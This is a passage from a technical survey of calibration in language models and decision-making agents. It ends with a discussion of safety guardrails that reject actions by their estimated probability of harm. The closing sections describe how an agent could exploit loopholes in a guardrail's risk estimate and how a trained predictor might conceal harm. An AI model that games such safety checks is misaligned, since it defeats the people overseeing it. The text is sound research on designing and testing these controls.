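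Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. Models with further training were often overconfident. In one comparison of Mistral-7B versions, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version further trained on human preferences. The first two were trained with log loss, which is a proper score, while the preference training used an objective that is not.

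Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were instead underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a modest share of the samples. The share of samples that agree can therefore understate how reliable a majority vote is.

All these results concern the top answer. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect full-distribution calibration, even though log loss rewards it. A model can correct its confidence by learning only how much to raise or lower the top answer's probability at each level of confidence. Correcting the whole distribution would require a separate adjustment for every probability vector, and there are far too many to learn from samples. Pretraining penalises errors in the lower probabilities but may not remove them.

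Adjusting token probabilities can correct some of the calibration error over meanings. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that fitting a single temperature to the token probabilities consistently improved calibration over meanings, and worked better than more flexible token-level corrections.

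### Agreement and stated confidence in commercial models

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, compared sampled agreement with stated confidence in five commercial models on three sets of difficult questions. They too sampled 50 responses per question, and used a language model to group them by meaning.

Sampling also inflates the measured confidence. If a model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each, the more common one makes up about 56 per cent of 50 samples on average, because random variation usually makes one appear more often. Wang and colleagues avoid this by choosing the answer from one half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. This lowered the calibration error in all 15 combinations of model and question set, but only by 0.006 to 0.020. Part of the gain may be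 a side effect of choosing from fewer samples, which sometimes picks an answer that is not the model's most likely one. That lowers the confidence, and any reduction makes an overconfident model look better calibrated.

The held-out version had a lower error than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations. For GPT-5.4 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the error was 0.18 with sampling and 0.52 with stated confidence. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the same questions, the error was higher with sampling, at 0.35, than with stated confidence, at 0.20. It gave its most common answer in about 84 per cent of samples, but its accuracy was 48 per cent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the error with sampling was between 0.44 and 0.67 for all five models.

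Errors this large show that agreement among samples is a poor substitute for accuracy. A model can give the same wrong answer in all 50 samples, which gives a confidence of 1. The study tests only the top answer, so it provides no evidence on whether the shares of the other answers were better calibrated.

### Training a model to give several answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to give three different answers in one response, each with a confidence. The reward is

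(number of correct answers) − (1/3) × Σᵢ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

where qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. An answer with probability p of being correct, stated honestly, adds p − p(1 − p)/3 to the expected reward. This rises with p, so the best response lists the three likeliest answers with their true probabilities.

The three tasks differ in how many answers can be right. DDXPlus asks for diagnoses that fit a patient's symptoms, and several may be correct. In MBPP, a set of programming problems, different programs can solve the same problem. The modified HotpotQA questions each have one correct answer, but the researchers removed some of the text needed to find it.

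The table shows two kinds of calibration error. Top-answer error is the usual confidence error. Set-level error compares the predicted probability that at least one of the three answers is right with how often at least one is.

| Training | DDXPlus: top / set | HotpotQA: top / set | MBPP: top / set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, reward for correctness | 0.34 / – | 0.48 / – | 0.56 / – |
| One answer, reward also for its confidence | 0.02 / – | 0.13 / – | 0.53 / – |
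| Three answers, reward for correctness | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.38 / 0.47 | 0.54 / 0.44 |
| Three answers, reward also for their confidences | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.44 | 0.37 / 0.26 |

On DDXPlus, the model trained to give three answers and their confidences did well on both measures, but its first diagnosis was correct only 43 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the model trained to give one answer and a confidence. On MBPP, both calibration and accuracy improved, though the errors remained large.

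HotpotQA is the exception. Rewarding the three confidences reduced set-level calibration error slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44, but the top-answer error was more than twice that of the model trained to give one answer with a confidence. Puri and colleagues trace this to the model's strong tendency to make the three confidences sum to 1, as if the list covered every possible answer. The right answer was among the three in less than 30 per cent of cases, so calibrated confidences would usually have had a much lower total, leaving most of the probability for unlisted answers. The tendency persisted through training, although the reward penalised it.

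Low errors on DDXPlus do not show that the whole distribution is calibrated either. For tasks with several correct answers, the set-level forecast is 1 minus the product of the chances that each answer is wrong. Swapping the confidences of the second and third diagnoses changes neither this forecast nor the top answer. A third measure, which pools all three answers, would reveal such a swap if it were consistent, and the error on that measure was low, at 0.04. But it groups different diagnoses that have the same confidence, so a model could still give one disease too much confidence and another too little.

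### Sampling from a stated distribution

Another approach is to train a model so that its samples follow a given distribution. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026), each prompt is a request for one random number from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and spread. The researchers used two methods to fine-tune 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters.

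The soft-target method computes the right probability for each next token. Suppose the model should pick a whole number from 1 to 10 with equal probability, and each digit is one token. Two of the ten numbers begin with "1", so the first token should be "1" with probability 0.2. After "1", the model should be equally likely to stop or add "0". If the token probabilities are correct in every context, multiplying them gives the correct probability for each whole answer, which rules out the error in the example of Spain and France. The hard-target method instead draws numbers from the distribution and trains the model on them with ordinary log loss. It worked about as well but used roughly ten times as many training steps.

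The researchers trained on 24 families of distributions and tested on 12 others, drawing 1,000 samples for each prompt. Both methods reduced the distance between the samples and the target by a median factor of two to four. The effect carried over to requests such as naming a random city. With soft targets, the share of distinct answers Qwen3-14B gave in 100 attempts at each request rose from 11 to 49 per cent.

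Greater variety made some results worse. GPT-OSS-20B gave more distinct answers on a test of creative responses, but their usefulness score fell from 3.8 to 2.2. The clearest decline was in arithmetic. For eight of the 12 models, the original version still had the best overall score on a set of general tests.

Baldelli and colleagues use "calibration" to mean that samples match a requested distribution, rather than that forecasts match events. The prompt supplies the right probabilities, so a model could accurately reproduce a 30 per cent chance of rain without being able to estimate that chance itself. Still, a model can learn to spread its answers as intended, which removes one obstacle to using its samples as forecasts.

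### Matching the spread of human answers

Some questions have no single right answer, and the goal is for a model's probabilities to match how often people give each answer. In *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) pursue this goal one question at a time with model editing, which changes a trained model's response to particular questions without retraining it. Their method, SoftEdit, learns a small change to the model's last layer for each edited question and applies it only when a new question is close enough in meaning to the edited one.

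The training objective has three parts. The first matches the model's distribution of answers to the human proportions on the edited question, the second keeps that distribution stable for similar questions, and the third lets it change when a related question clearly needs a different answer. The tests covered three language models and three models that also take images. The human answers came from ProtoQA, a set of common-sense questions, and VQAv2, in which ten people answered each question about a picture. In the main tests, the researchers edited questions the model had initially got wrong.

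The table shows one model of each kind. A match of 1 means the model's distribution is identical to the human one. An answer counts as acceptable if at least one person gave it.

| Model and method | Match, edited question | Match, reworded question | Acceptable answers, edited question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unedited | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2% |
| Fine-tuned on the most common answer | 0.52 | 0.48 | 96% |
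| Fine-tuned on all answers | 0.74 | 0.61 | 98% |
| SoftEdit | 0.97 | 0.92 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unedited | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1% |
| Fine-tuned on the most common answer | 0.48 | 0.41 | 98% |
| Fine-tuned on all answers | 0.81 | 0.55 | 100% |
| SoftEdit | 0.95 | 0.72 | 98% |

A good top answer gives little evidence about the rest of the distribution. Fine-tuning on the most common answer made nearly every response acceptable, but the match with the human distribution was only about a half.

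SoftEdit received the answer distributions for the edited questions as input, so its scores on those questions are less impressive than they look. The reworded questions are a better test, and related questions with a different spread of answers are harder still. On the related questions, Qiu and colleagues report a match of 0.61 for LLaVA and 0.47 for Llama, up from 0.27 and 0.07 before editing. The VQAv2 targets are also imprecise. If 30 per cent of people would give a particular answer, its share in a sample of ten people typically varies by about 14 percentage points.

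### Forecasting the 2026 World Cup

Football matches directly test stated distributions, because each match has the same three possible outcomes (a win for either team or a draw) and the result comes after the forecast. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four models with web access for the probability of each outcome in all 104 matches. They also converted bookmakers' odds into probabilities for comparison.

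| Forecaster | Accuracy | Top-answer calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.116 | 0.4705 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.3% | 0.111 | 0.4729 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.068 | 0.4828 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68.3% | 0.097 | 0.4706 |
| Betting market | 68.3% | – | 0.4688 |

Among the four models, good calibration of the top answer did not mean a good distribution over all answers. Gemini had the best top-answer calibration but the worst Brier score, and the reverse was true of Claude.

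But the evidence is weak. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose 104 confidences fell evenly into five bins would have a measured error of about 0.08 by chance alone, which is close to all four figures. Gemini's poor Brier score comes entirely from the 32 knockout matches, where it scored 0.477 and the other models scored between 0.425 and 0.429. In the 72 group matches, its 0.485 was the best of the four. A worse Brier score may also reflect less sharp forecasts rather than worse calibration.

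All four models were underconfident in their top answers, but Ding and colleagues note that favourites won slightly more often than the betting market had implied. One tournament is too little data to tell whether the models are consistently underconfident or favourites happened to win more often than usual.

Schröder and colleagues tested seven models on the same 104 matches and found that web access improved the Brier score by only 0.023. They are extending their platform to national leagues, which play dozens of matches a week. After 2,000 matches, chance would produce a top-answer error of only about 0.02 in the five-bin example. That would also be enough matches to check the probabilities of wins, draws and losses separately.

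## When an AI system acts on its own probabilities

When an AI system uses its own probabilities to choose its actions, its forecasts can affect both what happens and which outcomes it observes. By contrast, a football forecast does not affect the match, and everyone learns the result whatever the forecast was. A coding agent that tries one of two repairs learns whether that repair works, but not whether the other would have. How the agent chooses also determines which of its forecasts matter, and a long plan combines many of them.

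### How choosing selects errors

Suppose a system predicts the chance that each of two actions, A and B, would succeed, and takes the action with the higher predicted chance. Four situations are equally common.

| Case | Predicted success (A, B) | True success (A, B) | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.2 | A |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.4 | B |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 | B |
| 4 | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.6 | A |

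The forecasts for each action are perfectly calibrated on their own. Action A has a forecast of 0.5 in cases 1 and 3, where its true success rates of 0.4 and 0.6 average 0.5, and its other two forecasts are correct. The same holds for B. But the system takes an action with a forecast of 0.5 only when the other action has a lower forecast, and the true rate is then 0.4. The true rate is 0.6 when the system rejects such an action. Over all four cases, the system's predicted success rate is 0.65, but its actual rate is 0.60.

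This error can lead to bad choices. If a third option succeeds 45 per cent of the time, the system still chooses an action that succeeds 40 per cent of the time in cases 1 and 2. Choosing the third option in those cases would raise the overall success rate to 62.5 per cent.

Smith and Winkler (2006) described the general effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be picked when its estimate is too high. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten such options, it would average 1.54. The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they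 corrected an error in their simulation.

Unbiased estimates can still be uncalibrated. Estimates are unbiased if, for a given true value, they average out to that value, and calibrated if, for a given estimate, the true values average out to that estimate. As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the value expected before the analysis. If the true values and the errors vary equally, the adjustment halves the distance between the two.

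Adjusting each option separately is not always enough. A and B are already calibrated separately, but A's forecast of 0.5 is too high when B's is 0.2 and too low when B's is 0.8. Calibration given both forecasts removes the problem, because it would require A to succeed half the time among all cases with the forecast pair (0.5, 0.2). The system's choice depends only on the pair, so it cannot change how often A succeeds within such a group. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (2012) gives the same reason in a study of which adverts to show. In general, selection changes the frequency behind a prediction unless it depends only on the prediction used for grouping.

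With many actions, grouping by the whole list of forecasts takes as much data as full-distribution calibration. Decision calibration needs less data and still detects the error here, because when the system takes A, the forecasts for A average 0.65 but A succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Checking only the highest forecast would also detect the error, although checking each action did not.

*VOILA* (2026), a question-answering system that decides which information is worth acquiring, relies on a stronger guarantee. If every predicted success rate is within ε of the true one, choosing by the predictions loses at most 2ε. The paper calls ε a calibration error, but ε is the largest gap between the predicted and true rates on any single question, while calibration limits only averages. In the four cases above, ε is 0.1 although each action's calibration error is zero.

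The curse also affects AI systems that improve themselves by trial and error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses loops that measure several proposed changes and keep the one with the best score. On fresh test data, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the spread of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the average highest value among that many draws from a standard normal distribution (0.85 for three changes). Accepting only apparent improvements makes the error worse if most proposals are harmful. Suppose a change lowers a system's score by 2 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The change will look like an improvement 16 per cent of the time, and in those cases its average measured gain is about 1 point.

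*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where every policy performs equally well, yet the fitted model predicts a gain from the chosen one. The best way to correct such predictions depends on their use, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best method for estimating the winner's value need not be the best for choosing a winner.

### Records of past behaviour

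An agent's records normally cover only the actions it took. In the records from the four cases, actions with a forecast of 0.5 succeed 40 per cent of the time, so recalibrating on them would change every forecast of 0.5 to 0.4. This corrects the forecasts for the actions the system takes, and the system would then rightly choose the third option in cases 1 and 2.

But suppose B becomes unavailable in case 3. A's true success rate there is 0.6, while its recalibrated forecast is 0.4, so the system would wrongly choose the third option. Records from an agent that chose between A and B at random would have shown a success rate of 0.5. Calibration therefore depends on the policy (the rule for choosing an action in each situation) that produced the data.

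A new policy can also reach situations that the old one avoided. Suppose a delivery robot has used a ramp only in dry conditions, where its model correctly forecast a 90 per cent chance of success. The model also forecasts 90 per cent for wet ramps, but the true figure is 50 per cent. The old records contain no wet crossings, so analysing them could not have revealed this error. If a new policy uses the ramp whenever the forecast exceeds 80 per cent, and half of the new crossings are wet, the robot will succeed only 70 per cent of the time.

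In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the results of its actions and uses these predictions to plan. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) proves that a calibrated model gives the correct average value of a policy, but it defines calibration over the states and actions that the same policy produces.

The result is correct but weak, because a model that always predicted the long-run frequencies of the next states would also meet its conditions but would not help find a better policy. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) needs a calibrated model to keep an agent safe during training, but describes guaranteeing calibration when conditions change as an open question. In practice, it uses an ensemble of separately trained models and treats their disagreement as a warning.

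An agent can get better data by sometimes trying actions it would not otherwise choose. One standard method picks the action with the highest plausible reward, which favours actions with uncertain results. In tests with 2,000 choices, Malik and colleagues found that recalibrating the uncertainty raised the total reward from 208 to 604 on census data and from 558 to 678 on forest data, where 1,200 was the best possible. On two artificial data sets that fitted the method's assumptions, recalibration made no real difference. Trying out actions in this way is unsuitable when a wrong action could cause serious harm.

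### Forecasts that change the outcome

Performative prediction is prediction that influences the data it is supposed to describe. Formally, the data distribution D(f) depends on the published predictor f. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, studies the case where the inputs x stay the same but the outcome y depends on both x and the forecast p. The paper uses the multicalibration condition, with tests on the input and the forecast, but applies it to the outcomes that occur after the forecast is published.

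Even so, an algorithm can efficiently find a predictor that meets the condition for many useful families of tests. With n observed forecasts and outcomes, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as when forecasts don't affect outcomes. This holds even if the outcome changes abruptly with the forecast.

A calibrated forecast can still be bad. Suppose depositors react to a published forecast so that a bank fails with exactly the forecast probability. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are then all calibrated. Those of 0 and 1 have an expected squared error of zero, but a forecast of 0.5 has an error of 0.25, the highest possible. Perdomo proves that calibrated forecasts can be this bad in general. Accuracy is not a sufficient goal either, because a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to prefer a forecast of 0 to a forecast of 1, which makes the bank fail.

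Other forecasts make themselves wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of an epidemic in which the government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and otherwise does nothing. There are few infections with distancing and many without it, so no single published number can be right. A forecaster could satisfy gradual tests by choosing at random between a number just below one half and one just above it, but this would be of little use to the government.

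A better solution is to give one forecast for each action, such as many infections without distancing and few with it. Both can be right if the forecast affects infections only through the government's action. An AI system that chooses its own actions should also forecast this way, although it can usually check only the forecast for the action it takes.

Predictors can also account for their own influence. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly recalibrate a model as people respond to its predictions, and guarantee that the risk stays within its limit throughout. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) discusses the tension between forecasting accurately and steering towards good outcomes, and notes that the problem can take the form of reinforcement learning.

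### Plans made of many forecasts

Malik and colleagues also tested whether calibration improves planning. In each round, their agent acts, trains its model on part of the data, recalibrates the model on the rest, and plans with the corrected probabilities. One task was to order perishable goods, using sales data for 100 products from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. Each day the planner compared 5,000 random order sequences for the next five days and placed the first day's order from the best one.

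| Planner | Waste | Unmet demand | Units wasted or short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated model | 2.2% | 2.8% | 16,793 |
| Original model | 1.0% | 5.4% | 20,506 |
| Stock of 1.5 times expected demand | 4.1% | 3.5% | 25,516 |

Recalibration reduced the total loss by 18 per cent according to these figures, although the paper's text gives 14 per cent. In a simulated running task, HalfCheetah, the recalibrated agent needed half as many samples as the previous leading method. The correction is simple, but the HalfCheetah model was recalibrated separately for each dimension of the state, because recalibrating the joint distribution would have been too hard to compute.

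Calibrated forecasts for each part of a plan are not enough to determine the risk of the whole plan. Suppose a plan is safe unless two safeguards both fail, and the model gives each a 10 per cent chance of failure, which is calibrated. Both will fail in 1 per cent of cases if the failures are independent, but in 10 per cent if they always coincide.

Errors also accumulate when a model starts each prediction from its previous one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough limit of ε × L^H / (L − 1) on the error after H steps, where ε is the error in one step and L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two states. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.2, the limit is about 0.3 after 10 steps and 12 after 30.

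The optimizer's curse grows with the number of plans. If 5,000 plans were equally good and their estimated values had independent errors, the highest estimate would exceed the plan's true value by about 3.7 standard deviations of the error. Real plans share many of their errors, so the effect is usually smaller. Still, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes planners that give high values to plans that could never succeed in reality. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) rightly concludes that average calibration does not establish calibration on the plans selected for execution or on rare hazards.

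*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) limits the damage from unreliable predictions by stopping an imagined plan when the ensemble's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The uncertainty score must separate familiar states from unfamiliar ones, but it need not be a calibrated probability. The network also used layer normalisation, which keeps its internal values within a stable range. Without it, prediction errors exploded in 16 of 18 set-ups.

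### Which calibration each task needs

| Task | What has to be right | Suitable notion |
|---|---|---|
| Answer or ask for help | the chance that the proposed answer is right | confidence calibration, or top-label calibration if the cost of an error depends on the answer |
| Choose among a few known actions | the average value of each action, where the system takes it and where it does not | decision calibration |
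| Plan towards goals not yet known | the probabilities of all outcomes together | full-distribution calibration |
| Avoid a rare disaster | the small probability of that outcome | classwise calibration for the disaster, at low probabilities |

Deciding when to ask for help is the easiest task to check. The helper's answer shows whether the system's own answer would have been right, and people can check a random sample of the questions the system answered alone. Choosing among a few known actions is harder to check because the developer needs results for actions the system would have rejected, which may require trials or a simulator.

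Checking calibration is much harder for goals that nobody has specified, because only full-distribution calibration covers every utility function. For plans, even the list of outcomes may be too long to check, since ten steps with three possible results each have 59,049 possible sequences. A developer can more realistically check calibration for each new goal when it arises, and restrict what the system may do until that check is done.

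Calibration of the top answer is almost no use for judging the risk of rare disasters, because a system can have it and still give zero probability to an outcome that happens once in a hundred cases. A direct check would need about 7,500 independent cases without a disaster, all from the conditions in which the system will act, to give 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a disaster is below 0.0004.

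### Rejecting actions by their probability of harm

Several proposals put a separate predictor, called a guardrail, between an AI system and its actions. The guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and rejects the action if that probability is too high. Harm is treated as a yes-or-no outcome, so if this one probability were calibrated, the average estimated risk of the accepted actions would match how often they cause harm. The calibration would have to hold for the actions the agent actually proposes.

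Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, suggest using the most cautious plausible theory of the world instead of an average over theories. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 given the data, and the probability that an action causes harm is 0.001 under the first, 0.01 under the second and 0.3 under the third. The weighted average is about 0.018, so a guardrail that applied a threshold of 0.02 to the average would accept the action. If the true theory were drawn at random with these probabilities, the average would be calibrated, yet far too low whenever the third theory was true.

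Their guardrail ranks the theories by probability. It keeps each theory that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it, then uses the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three theories and gives a risk of 0.3. With α = 0.1, it drops the third and gives 0.01, which is lower than the average. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the risk. This guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list and the theories' probabilities to be computed correctly, but it does not require calibrated forecasts.

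The paper tested the idea on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. The guardrail blocked almost everything with α near 0, and explosions were frequent with α near 1. For large α, the guardrail still overestimated the risk of most actions, but it usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous ones, which had a 0.5 probability of causing an explosion.

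Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its threshold was 0.1. An agent that takes a risk of 0.1 at each of 25 steps has a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, the limit for each step would have to be about 0.0004.

Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate. This problem is another example of the optimizer's curse. If a guardrail wrongly accepts 1 per cent of dangerous actions, and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes 100 such actions has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

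Guardrails for language models apply similar ideas to text. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates the probability that a partly written response will become unsafe, so that the system can stop it early. It learns this from repeated samples of how the response continues, and it was better calibrated than other guardrails across several models and data sets. The probability does not measure how much harm the text would cause. *SAGE* (2026) distinguishes five levels of danger, from benign to imminent severe harm, and uses the highest expected loss among all beliefs consistent with calibrated evidence. This resembles the robust rules for partly calibrated forecasts.

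*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a more ambitious guardrail called Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. The paper acknowledges that the system's estimates can fail for scenarios to which it assigns almost no probability, and suggests rejecting questions about them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory. The predictor it describes is meant to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its prior beliefs and its data. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions, which removes the incentive to make the bank fail. If several forecasts would be right once published, separate code chooses among them by explicit criteria, such as the lowest risk of harm.

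The accuracy argument assumes that, with enough training, the predictor comes close to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions it will face. This assumption is much stronger than calibration, but it is not enough against an agent that searches for the remaining questions, and the paper excludes adversarial questions from its scope. The paper also excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by limited data or computation. Even the posterior may underestimate a danger if the data contain too little about it.

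The safety argument addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that conceals harm. According to the paper, this is unlikely because concealment would take many coordinated errors. In its example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversation turns each. If 1 per cent of predictors made the necessary error on any one turn, and the errors were independent, only a fraction of 10^−20000 would make all of them. But the errors may have a common cause, such as a tendency to underestimate one kind of harm. The theorem does not assume independence. Its bound is the product of the highest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss and the most by which training can increase that share. Neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

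The guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with withholding it. The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Suppose each release multiplies the odds by 1.1, just within the limit. After 100 releases, odds of one in a million would grow to about 1.4 in 100. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate limit on the total risk, but leave open how to divide it among individual releases.
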